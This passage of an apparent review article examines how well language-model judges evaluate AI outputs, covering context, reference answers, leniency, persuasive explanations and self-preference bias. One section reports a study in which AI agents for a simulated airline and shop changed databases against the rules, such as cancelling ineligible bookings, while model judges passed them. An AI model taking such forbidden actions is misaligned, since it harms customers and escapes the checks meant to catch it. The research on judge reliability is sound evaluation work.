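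Even when a claim gets the same verdict with and without its context, the verdict without context can rest on the wrong evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a text that describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the extracted claim says only that "Miller has been described as an architect", a judge could confirm it with a search result about a Miller who designs buildings. For 7% to 8% of Claimify's claims, each version was supported by the evidence found for it, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one.

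Extraction rarely adds anything false. In a separate check, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the source text. But following from the source is a weaker requirement than Choi's second condition, because a claim can follow from a sentence and still leave out much of its detail. For example, "The American flag has numerous stars" follows from a sentence that gives the number as 50.

Claimify also discards sentences whose ambiguity the surrounding text can't resolve, which are up to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. Removing this step did not significantly change the verdict test results. The step can also overlook a missing date, as Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, but nobody can check it without knowing the period.

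### Questions that leave out what the user needs

A judge of answers may see the whole question and still not know what the person wanted. How good a reply to "Is coffee good for you?" is depends partly on whether the person has high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 questions from five collections used to test chatbots. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some questions in more than one category.

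For 1,881 of these questions, the researchers had models invent up to ten follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." Judges compared answers from three pairs of chatbots, with and without this context. Five models judged each pair on the full set, and three people judged each pair on 100 questions.

When only the judges saw the context, agreement among the model judges rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. Agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 points, which was not statistically significant for any of the three pairs. When the chatbots had also seen the context before answering, the increase among people was significant for one pair.

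These increases matter more than their size suggests. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of judges who sided with the majority. By that measure, three people choosing at random between two answers would score 75%, or 63% if they also called a third of the comparisons ties. The study's judges scored 66% to 71% without context, so they may have agreed little more often than they would have by chance.

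The table shows the percentage of comparisons each chatbot won when the answers stayed the same and only the judges' information changed. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Chatbots compared | People, no context | People, with context | Model judges, no context | Model judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 39–53 | 54–46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 47–47 | 45–55 |
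| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 55–39 | 47–53 |

Adding context reversed the model judges' ranking of all three pairs, although Claude had led the second by only 0.3 points. It reversed none of the people's rankings. With context, the model judges agreed with each other more, but they picked the same winner as people in only one pair, down from two. The human results come from 100 questions per pair, so some of those rankings could be wrong.

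Malaviya and colleagues suggest that models check each stated requirement and magnify small differences in how well the answers meet them. This is consistent with the drop in the model judges' ties, from 6–8% of comparisons to less than 1%. The invented context gave the judges a common standard, but it also limits what the experiment can show, because the person who originally asked about coffee may have had normal blood pressure.

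### Having the documents is not enough

Some answers have to stay within a set of documents, as when a chatbot answers questions from a company's files. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which tests judges of such answers on 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, each with its source text. In order of priority, the judge considers whether the question should have been answered or declined, which answer is more faithful to the source, which is more complete, and which is more concise.

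Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and had to choose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 55.3%, but its results varied greatly depending on why one answer was better.

| Why one answer was better | o1 on questions | o1 on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| It answered, and the source contained the answer | 96.0% | not tested |
| It declined, and the source did not contain the answer | 48.4% | not tested |
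| It was more faithful to the source | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| It was more complete | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| It was more concise | 15.3% | 27.0% |

A score of 15.3% is worse than guessing, which suggests that o1 usually preferred the longer answer. The longer answers in that group averaged 281 tokens, compared with 116 for the concise ones. Telling the judges only the criterion that mattered for each pair helped a little, mostly with conciseness and with questions that couldn't be answered from the source.

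Judges also sometimes chose correctly for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges. The judges' scores fell by about 20 points on average when a correct choice also needed the correct reason. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably score higher.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) also suggests that the value of context depends on the material. Judges assessed the safety of requests to chatbots, with and without information explaining each request. The information consistently helped on one set of requests but made no significant difference on another.

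### Which information bears on the task?

Forensic scientists have a test for deciding what an examiner should know. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* advises examiners to rely only on information that bears on their task. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, expresses this in probabilities. Let E be what an examiner observes in two fingerprints, H the proposition that they come from the same finger, and A the proposition that they don't. Further information I is task-irrelevant if

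p(E | H, I) = p(E | H) and p(E | A, I) = p(E | A)

If either equation fails, the information is relevant. A curved surface changes how closely two prints from the same finger should match, so the examiner needs to know if a print came from one. A suspect's confession makes guilt more likely, but it doesn't change how similar the prints should look, whether or not they came from the same finger.

The same test works for a judge if H means that a piece of work is sound and A means that it is faulty. The original requirements are relevant because they affect what sound work should look like. The fact that most claims to have broken modern encryption are false is irrelevant by this test, although it matters a great deal for the final conclusion. The person who receives the verdict can take it into account afterwards.

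Some commentators reply that irrelevant information can make an examiner's conclusions more accurate. Thompson accepts that it can, but points out that a court may then count the same evidence twice, once directly and once through the examiner. The court may therefore be wrong more often even though the examiner is right more often. This is called the criminalist's paradox.

Thompson also calculated how much weaker a declared match becomes as evidence when an examiner is more willing to declare one. In a model fitted to a large study of fingerprint examiners, a declared match was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. Lowering the threshold for a match by about a quarter of a standard deviation cut this ratio to around 250, and lowering it by about one standard deviation cut it to 39. The ratio falls because false matches are very rare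 at first, so a lower threshold increases them by a much larger factor than true matches. Similarly, if a judge becomes more willing to approve work after hearing that a colleague liked it, each approval is weaker evidence that the work is sound.

### Revealing information in stages

Some information is both relevant and biasing. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print eventually, but seeing it first can affect which details the examiner notices in the print from the crime scene. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records an analysis, with a level of confidence for each judgement, before seeing the suspect's print.

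An earlier version of the procedure let examiners change their first analysis freely as long as they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues wanted to limit these changes. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add details but not delete any. It could also let examiners revise a tentative judgement fairly easily but require a blind review by someone else to reverse a confident one.

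A later version extends the procedure to other kinds of evidence. In *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) order information by rating how biasing, objective and relevant it is, each on a five-point scale. They give the suspect's sample the highest rating for relevance but 4 out of 5 for biasing power, so the examiner should see it late. The first examiner's conclusion is rated equally biasing and has the lowest rating for relevance, so a second examiner shouldn't see it at all.

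Kukucka (2022) cites a study in which examiners checking a colleague's work disagreed with it 12.5% of the time when they knew the colleague's conclusion and 42.3% when they didn't. The gap suggests that much of the agreement in the first group came from knowing the conclusion, but it doesn't show which group was right more often.

### What to put in a judge's brief

For a judge of claims or AI outputs, these principles suggest the following division.

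| When the judge sees it | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | the work, the original request, the criteria, the source documents, and any population, comparison or date the claim depends on | without these, the judge may assess a different claim |
| After a first verdict | the producer's reasoning and an earlier reviewer's specific objections | they can expose a mistake, but they also argue for a conclusion |
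| Not at all | the author's identity, earlier scores, and what will happen if the work fails | they can sway the verdict without bearing on whether the work is sound |

The original request belongs in the first row, even though Song's reviewers did no better when they had the instructions. A reviewer could find most of Song's planted errors from the work alone, but not the five-minute expiry in Farrag's example.

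Staged disclosure with a language model should use a new session for the second stage, with the additional information included and the first verdict left out. If both stages take place in one conversation, the model may stick to its first verdict, as Kumaran's experiment suggests. A new session avoids this problem, which remains with human judges because they can't forget their first verdict. Running each stage several times would help separate the effect of the additional information from random variation.

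### Who decides what is relevant?

Experts often disagree about what to put in the brief. *What do Forensic Analysts Consider Relevant to their Decision Making?*, a summary from the forensic research centre CSAFE, describes a survey of 183 analysts in four fields. They rated 16 types of information as essential, irrelevant or worth reviewing if available, which gave 64 combinations of field and information type. Analysts in the same field agreed unanimously on only three of these combinations and directly contradicted each other on 45. More than three quarters of the analysts still agreed on 36 of the 64.

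The problem is worse when the person who produced the work also writes the brief. That person can leave out a requirement the work fails to meet, deliberately or because it no longer seems important.

When two people disagree about whether a judge should be told something, they can record the judge's verdict before and after revealing it to see whether the disagreement matters. Suppose the disputed information is that a treatment's manufacturer paid for the trial. If the verdict stays the same, they don't need to settle the disagreement for this claim. If it changes, they can look at why. The judge may have gone back and found that the report omits a planned measurement, a fault anyone can check, or may simply have marked the trial down because of who paid for it.

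Dror and colleagues concede that documenting a change makes a possible bias visible but doesn't remove it. Comparing two verdicts also can't show the effect of information that nobody thought to include. A judge should therefore be allowed to say that a claim can't be assessed as stated, and what information is missing. For the claim "the treatment doubled survival", that would be a better answer than yes or no.

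## Can a judge assess an answer it could not have produced?

A judge may have the full claim, the original request and the criteria, and still not know enough to tell whether the answer is right. People often assume this matters little, because checking an answer tends to be easier than finding it. Few people could find the two prime factors of 8,633 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 × 97 gives that number. Similarly, a judge can check a single step of a proof by reading it, or find out whether a program passes a test by running it.

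Other answers can't be checked from their text alone. If someone gives the year in which two countries signed an obscure treaty, a judge that doesn't know the year can't tell whether the answer is right. An argument can also look complete while relying on an unstated assumption. To notice the gap, the judge has to think of the assumption itself, which may take as much understanding as writing the argument.

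In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared how well models answer questions with how well they judge answers. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions on which it gave both right and wrong answers. This produced 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer in much the same style. The labels came from answer keys and software tests, not from anyone's preferences. Four models then answered the questions themselves and judged the pairs.

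| Model | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

All four models were better at judging mathematics than at doing it, but better at writing programs than at judging them. The judges only read the programs, whereas the labels came from tests that ran them. Across all subjects, three of the four models judged answers about as well as they solved problems. The samples are small, with 56 pairs in mathematics and 42 in coding.

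Judging was also scored more strictly than the percentages suggest. As in ContextualJudgeBench, a judge had to be right with the answers in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25%. Guessing would score 50% only if the judge kept the same choice when the answers were swapped. Tan and colleagues' description of GPT-4o's 50.9% with the simplest prompt as no better than guessing is correct only against that 50% baseline.

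### JudgeBench two years later

In the first results, models that reason at length before answering scored highest. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9%, while the best of the other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 64.3%. In 2026, Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on the same pairs. Kappa ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B, a 2024 model, to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o scored 0.309.

The raw agreement behind those kappas was 65.6% for Mixtral and 95.6% for Claude. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Norman and colleagues took a single judgement of each pair. That difference alone probably explains why GPT-4o rose from 56.6% to 66.7%, but it can't explain all of the improvement among the best judges. That improvement came even though the judges' long reasoning was switched off or restricted. Some of the newer models, such as GPT-5.4 (kappa 0.606),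 might have done better with it.

The judges differed far more on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences and kappa ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A model's agreement with human preferences is therefore a poor guide to whether it can spot the wrong answer.

A judge's score on JudgeBench also depends on which model wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o, which had scored lower than Claude on the original pairs, scored 53.9% on the new ones. A 2026 model that judges nearly every JudgeBench pair correctly is checking a 2024 model's answers, and may have seen the questions in training. A fresh evaluator that is another copy of the model that produced the answer has a harder task,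 closer to Claude's when it judged its own answers.

### Grading questions the judge gets wrong

A fresh evaluator with no reference answer must rely on what it already knows. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this reduces a judge's accuracy. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and experts marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges, choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question.

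The table splits the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. The figures are kappas with the experts' verdicts.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
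| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, the judges were much worse on questions they had answered wrongly. Those questions were presumably harder to judge too, but the human-written reference restored most of the agreement, so the judges mainly lacked the correct answer. On these questions even Qwen, a small model, did far better with the reference than GPT-4o did without one. The benefit was just as large when GPT-4o marked one answer at a time, with kappa rising from 0.16 to 0.81.

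The experts marked with the same reference answers as the judge, which probably raises the figures in the last column somewhat. If a reference answer contained a mistake, the experts and the judge could both have followed it.

A reference helps because it is correct, whoever wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed, and 0.46 with no reference. When the researchers edited the human references to make them wrong, average kappa fell to 0.21.

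Krumdick and colleagues also checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions. They found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

### Accepting good work and catching bad work

A judge that doesn't know the answer tends to err by accepting bad answers. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a National University of Singapore study that used 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the programs, and the same 14 then judged whether the feedback was valid. Overall, they accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

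Overall accuracy hides this failure when most of the work is good. If p is the share of items that are valid, then

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

When 90% of the feedback is valid, specificity determines only a tenth of a judge's overall accuracy. The table compares three judges, using a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% for the typical one.

| Judge | Accuracy, 90% valid | Accuracy, 50% valid | Bad items caught out of 100 |
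|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Typical model in the study | 88.9% | 60.5% | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 68.7% | about 54 |

The ranking in the first column is the reverse of what someone who wants to catch errors needs. The usual fix is to use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which always equals the figure in the 50% column.

The same leniency makes it hard to compare systems. Suppose 90% of one model's feedback is valid and 70% of another's. The typical judge would accept 93.9% of the first model's feedback and 89.7% of the second's, so a 20-point difference would look like about four points.

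Judges are probably lenient in part because fluent text looks right until someone finds a fault in it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges that scored single answers without a reference. Their scores bunched near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most answers seeming strong in isolation. Li, Wu and colleagues found in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* that both models and paid online workers had difficulty picking out the rare bad texts, though the models did better overall.

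The pattern can reverse when there is an official answer to compare with. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, had a model judge and human raters assess GPT-4o's answers to questions with official answers. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that the raters considered correct and accepted only 3% of those they considered wrong. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the judge required.

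### Explanations that make a judge lenient

Answers often come with an explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help judges, using 14 models that can read images. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. The judges saw each answer without an explanation and with various supporting explanations, all written by GPT-5.4 mini.

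| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A judge may miss more errors because it has become more lenient, accepting more right and wrong answers alike, or because it has become worse at telling them apart. The judges' rejections of wrong answers fell by about 13 points, but their overall accuracy fell by less than two because they also rejected fewer right answers.

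Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, measures a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from its readiness to accept answers. The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how right it looks, and that the judge accepts any answer above a threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the impressions left by a typical right answer and a typical wrong one. The criterion, c, shows where the threshold lies.

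d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A lower c means a more lenient judge. With the average rates in the table, a plain justification moves c from −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ goes from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge separately and also found a clear average shift towards acceptance and no clear average change in discrimination. Discrimination improved for about half of the judges and worsened for the others.

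Leniency is easier to repair than a reduced ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A developer can correct for leniency by raising the pass mark, for example by accepting only answers that the judge calls "definitely correct". A higher pass mark wouldn't help where the judge gets worse at telling the answers apart, as seemed to happen in Khullar's study of patches. It also doesn't make a comparison between two systems fair if only one explains its answers.

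How an explanation affected the judges depended on its content. Generic text made them very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, which on average worked no better than a plain justification. Seeing an explanation lowered the open models' rejections of wrong answers by around 20 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw one.

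Being able to answer a question only partly protected the judges from accepting wrong answers to it. On 70 easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, the judges rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers presented alone and 77% of those presented with a persuasive argument. Because all the proposed answers in this set were wrong, we can't tell whether the arguments made the judges more willing to accept any answer or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

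Judges shown persuasive arguments rejected about 25% more wrong answers, in relative terms, when told to be conservative, and about 13% more when told to solve the problem before judging. The benefit depended on the model. The conservative instruction added 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B and subtracted one point for InternVL3.5 8B.

### What reference answers and tools repair

A correct reference answer gives a judge a fact it doesn't know, so it works best for questions with one right answer. It can make judgments of summaries worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that showing a judge the original news article made its complaints about a summary more precise, but adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of that gain. Many different summaries of an article are acceptable, and a judge comparing two of them may treat a harmless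 difference as a mistake.

Seeing the source text can help a judge catch errors it would otherwise miss. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a chatbot replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price per square foot. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with source texts, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it did worse without the source than the cheapest did with it.

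Feedback from a judge without the necessary information can be worse than no feedback. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise answers that were supposed to meet a list of requirements. The answers met 84% of the requirements before revision, but only 70% after the model followed comments from a judge that hadn't seen the task. When the model was told to revise without any comments, its answers met 87%.

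A judge with tools can settle questions that it couldn't settle by reading alone. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied AI agents handling customer requests for a simulated airline and shop. In 11 cases, human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database when the rules forbade it, such as by cancelling an ineligible booking. The conversations ended politely, and the model judge passed 10 or all 11 of them, depending on what it was shown. A stronger judge passed six. When it also had the company's policy, it caught all 11, but it failed most of the cases in which the agent had acted correctly.

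A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model, by checking whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one. The comparison with the judges isn't quite even, because the rule used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was needed, and a real airline wouldn't have that key. The rule would also pass an agent that cancelled the wrong booking, because it doesn't check which change was made.

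## Do models favour their own outputs?

A fresh evaluator is often another copy of the model that produced the work. Even without access to the conversation behind the work, it may rate the work too highly because the result resembles what it would have written. This tendency to favour one's own outputs beyond what their quality warrants is called self-preference. It can occur in a new session with no sign of who wrote what, unlike the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when work appeared in the judge's own earlier turn.

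### Why a win rate cannot measure it

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer, but it can be badly misleading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. The same models then ranked all the answers to each question, without names and in random order. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 18.8%. The panel as a whole also ranked Claude's answers best and Qwen's worst, so the gap may reflect differences in answer quality as well as bias.

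Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem in a formula:

P(judge prefers its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is how much better the judge's own answer really is, b is the judge's bias towards it, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns their sum into the probability that the judge picks it. A judge picks its own answers 88% of the time if they are much better and it has no bias (δ = 2, b = 0), or if they are equally good and it has a strong bias (δ = 0, b = 2), so we can't tell from the win rate alone whether a judge is biased.

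The formula also shows why estimates of the bias depend on how the two answers compare in quality. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 percentage points to the win rate of the judge's own answer when the two are equally good, but only 4 points when the judge's answer is much better.

### Separating bias from quality

One remedy is to compare the judge's verdicts with reference labels. Chen and colleagues used the majority verdict of three other models as the label, then subtracted the win rate under those labels from the judge's own. For example, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of cases, but the three models chose them in 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers relative to the labels. The method depends on accurate labels, and when people compared 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with the three models on 74.

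Another remedy is to have different judges assess the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of freely downloadable models, a family being the models a company releases under one name. Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. No judge assessed text it had written itself, so the study measures only own-family preference. The table gives each family's average share of the vote, and a pair of answers counts as a tie if the winner changed with the order.

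| Writer | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges | Difference between judges | Own judge's vote for it minus its vote for other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | +0.056 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | −0.004 |

Comparing judges on the same answers shows that Qwen and Yi favour their own answers equally, by 7.6 percentage points. The last column compares results within a single judge, so it mixes bias with quality. It makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased because Qwen wrote the best answers of the four and Yi the worst.

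When judges score answers instead of choosing between them, differences in strictness also distort measures of self-preference. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, out of 5, than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Ranks remove differences in strictness because every judge assigns the same eight places.

Comparing judges does not show which one is right. It also misses any bias they all share, because that bias cancels out.

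### Recognition or familiarity?

Two papers from 2024 proposed the explanations that later work has tested. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied news summaries and found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models rated text with low perplexity higher than people did, and suggested that judges favour text that is familiar to them, whoever wrote it.

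Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. The model reads the text and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is then

exp(−average of log p)

so a text whose tokens typically had a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one whose tokens typically had a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it chose words that it considered probable.

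Awuni and colleagues found almost exactly those figures, 2 for answers from the judge's own family and 4 for answers from other families. When they added predictability to their statistical model, the own-family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability caused that part of the effect, because something else, such as a shared idea of a good answer, could make a text both easier to predict and more highly rated. They also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer.

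Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" or humorous style. Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Some of the preference remained, so it may depend partly on content.

They also trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations, and the models' excess preferences were then only 2.1 and 1.1 points. The paper gives two different sets of scores for the comparison models (10.5 and 2.1 in one place, 6.1 and 7.6 in another), so the size of the drop is uncertain. Even if the models became no fairer as judges, the drop could have occurred because they started to write alike, which would leave each with less of its own style to prefer.

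*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference using outputs that contained none of the models' own wording. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients, such as descriptions of characters or events, from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The selections differed enough between models that a simple program could tell which model had made one 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The ten models then scored all the selections without being told which model had made each one. Chae and colleagues found a self-preference of 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for the judges' strictness and the quality of the selections and leaving out two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

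They take this as evidence against familiarity, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But the familiarity explanation is mainly about wording, and here every model used the same sentences. If judges prefer predictable wording, self-preference should disappear in this experiment, as it did.

### The uncertainty objection

Chen and colleagues reported their largest self-preference, 41.7 percentage points, for the tiny model Qwen2.5 0.5B, and only 2.1 points for Qwen2.5 14B. The smaller model may have been choosing at random rather than favouring itself. A judge that chooses at random between two answers picks its own half the time, so if its answer should win only 8% of the time, it will appear to have a bias of 42 points.

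Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, build on this to make a general objection to earlier studies. Those studies looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse, and counted every vote for it as unjustified self-preference. But a judge that couldn't answer a question well will often misjudge anyone's answer to it. Before calling its votes self-preference, we need to know how often it votes for other models' bad answers.

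Their baseline starts with a question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer, according to an answer key or a neutral judge. They record the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer. Next they find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to the same reference answer, put those in place of the judge's answer, and record the probability again. Self-preference is the difference:

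self-preference = P(vote for own bad answer) − P(vote for another model's bad answer)

The second comparison is just as hard to judge but doesn't include the judge's own output. If the judge is only guessing, the two probabilities should be equal. For Qwen2.5 0.5B on open-ended requests, they were 49.8% and 50.0%, so its apparent bias disappeared.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this baseline, covering 37,448 comparisons. They conclude that uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. That 44% included results on the summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had studied. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries about half the time, and for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage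 points more often.

### How much bias is left?

The 89.6% reduction is an average of very different results. It matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in 50 of the 54 experiments, leaving out the four on summaries. A bias that reversed direction counts as a reduction of more than 100%, so judges that penalised their own outputs offset judges that still favoured theirs. In the 28 experiments where a significant bias remained, the remaining bias was on average about a quarter of the original figure.

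The table shows some of the results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

| Judge | Voted for its own wrong answer | Voted for other models' wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | +12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |

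The larger models in both families still had a substantial bias. They also answered more questions correctly, so their results are based on fewer cases, 50 for the largest Qwen and 58 for the largest Llama.

"Uncertainty" is an imprecise name for what the baseline removes. A judge may vote for a wrong answer because it is guessing or because it firmly believes that answer. If it wrongly believes the answer is B, it will choose B when answering and approve B when judging, whoever wrote it. Repeating the judgement won't average out this consistent mistake.

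The baseline may also remove some real bias. The replacement answer can come from any other model whose answer had the same outcome, including one from the judge's own family. If the judge favours its family's style, subtracting the baseline removes that preference along with the guessing. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they restricted the replacements to models of similar ability, or to answers with the same mistake, but neither restriction excludes models from the judge's family.

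For someone choosing a fresh evaluator, the size of the effect before subtraction matters at least as much as the size after it. Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, and those errors go uncaught whether the cause is favouritism or ignorance. Using a different judge may help in both cases, but hiding the author won't help if the judge can't tell that the answer is wrong.

### Does the medical study answer the objection?

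Ansari and colleagues found that all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 1.26 places when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without the scoring criteria, so the criteria did not cause the gap.

Random judging can also produce this pattern, but only for weak answers. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put each at 4.5 on average. That would raise the judge's own answer if the other judges put it seventh, which would look like self-preference, but lower it if they put it second. The average places in the table follow from the published win rates and rank differences.

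| Judge | Place it gave its own answer | Place the other judges gave it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

A little randomness would explain Qwen's result but can't explain the others, since it would move Terra's and Claude's answers down and could move Sol's up by only about 0.2 places. Claude's difference is nearly as large as possible, because no answer can rank higher than first.

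Something similar probably happened in Chae's experiment. The two judges that barely distinguished between selections gave their own selections almost the same average scores as everyone else's. But a judge that scores everything at about 5.5 appears to favour its own weak work when the other judges score that work lower. Including those two judges raised the estimated self-preference from 0.003 to 0.181 points.

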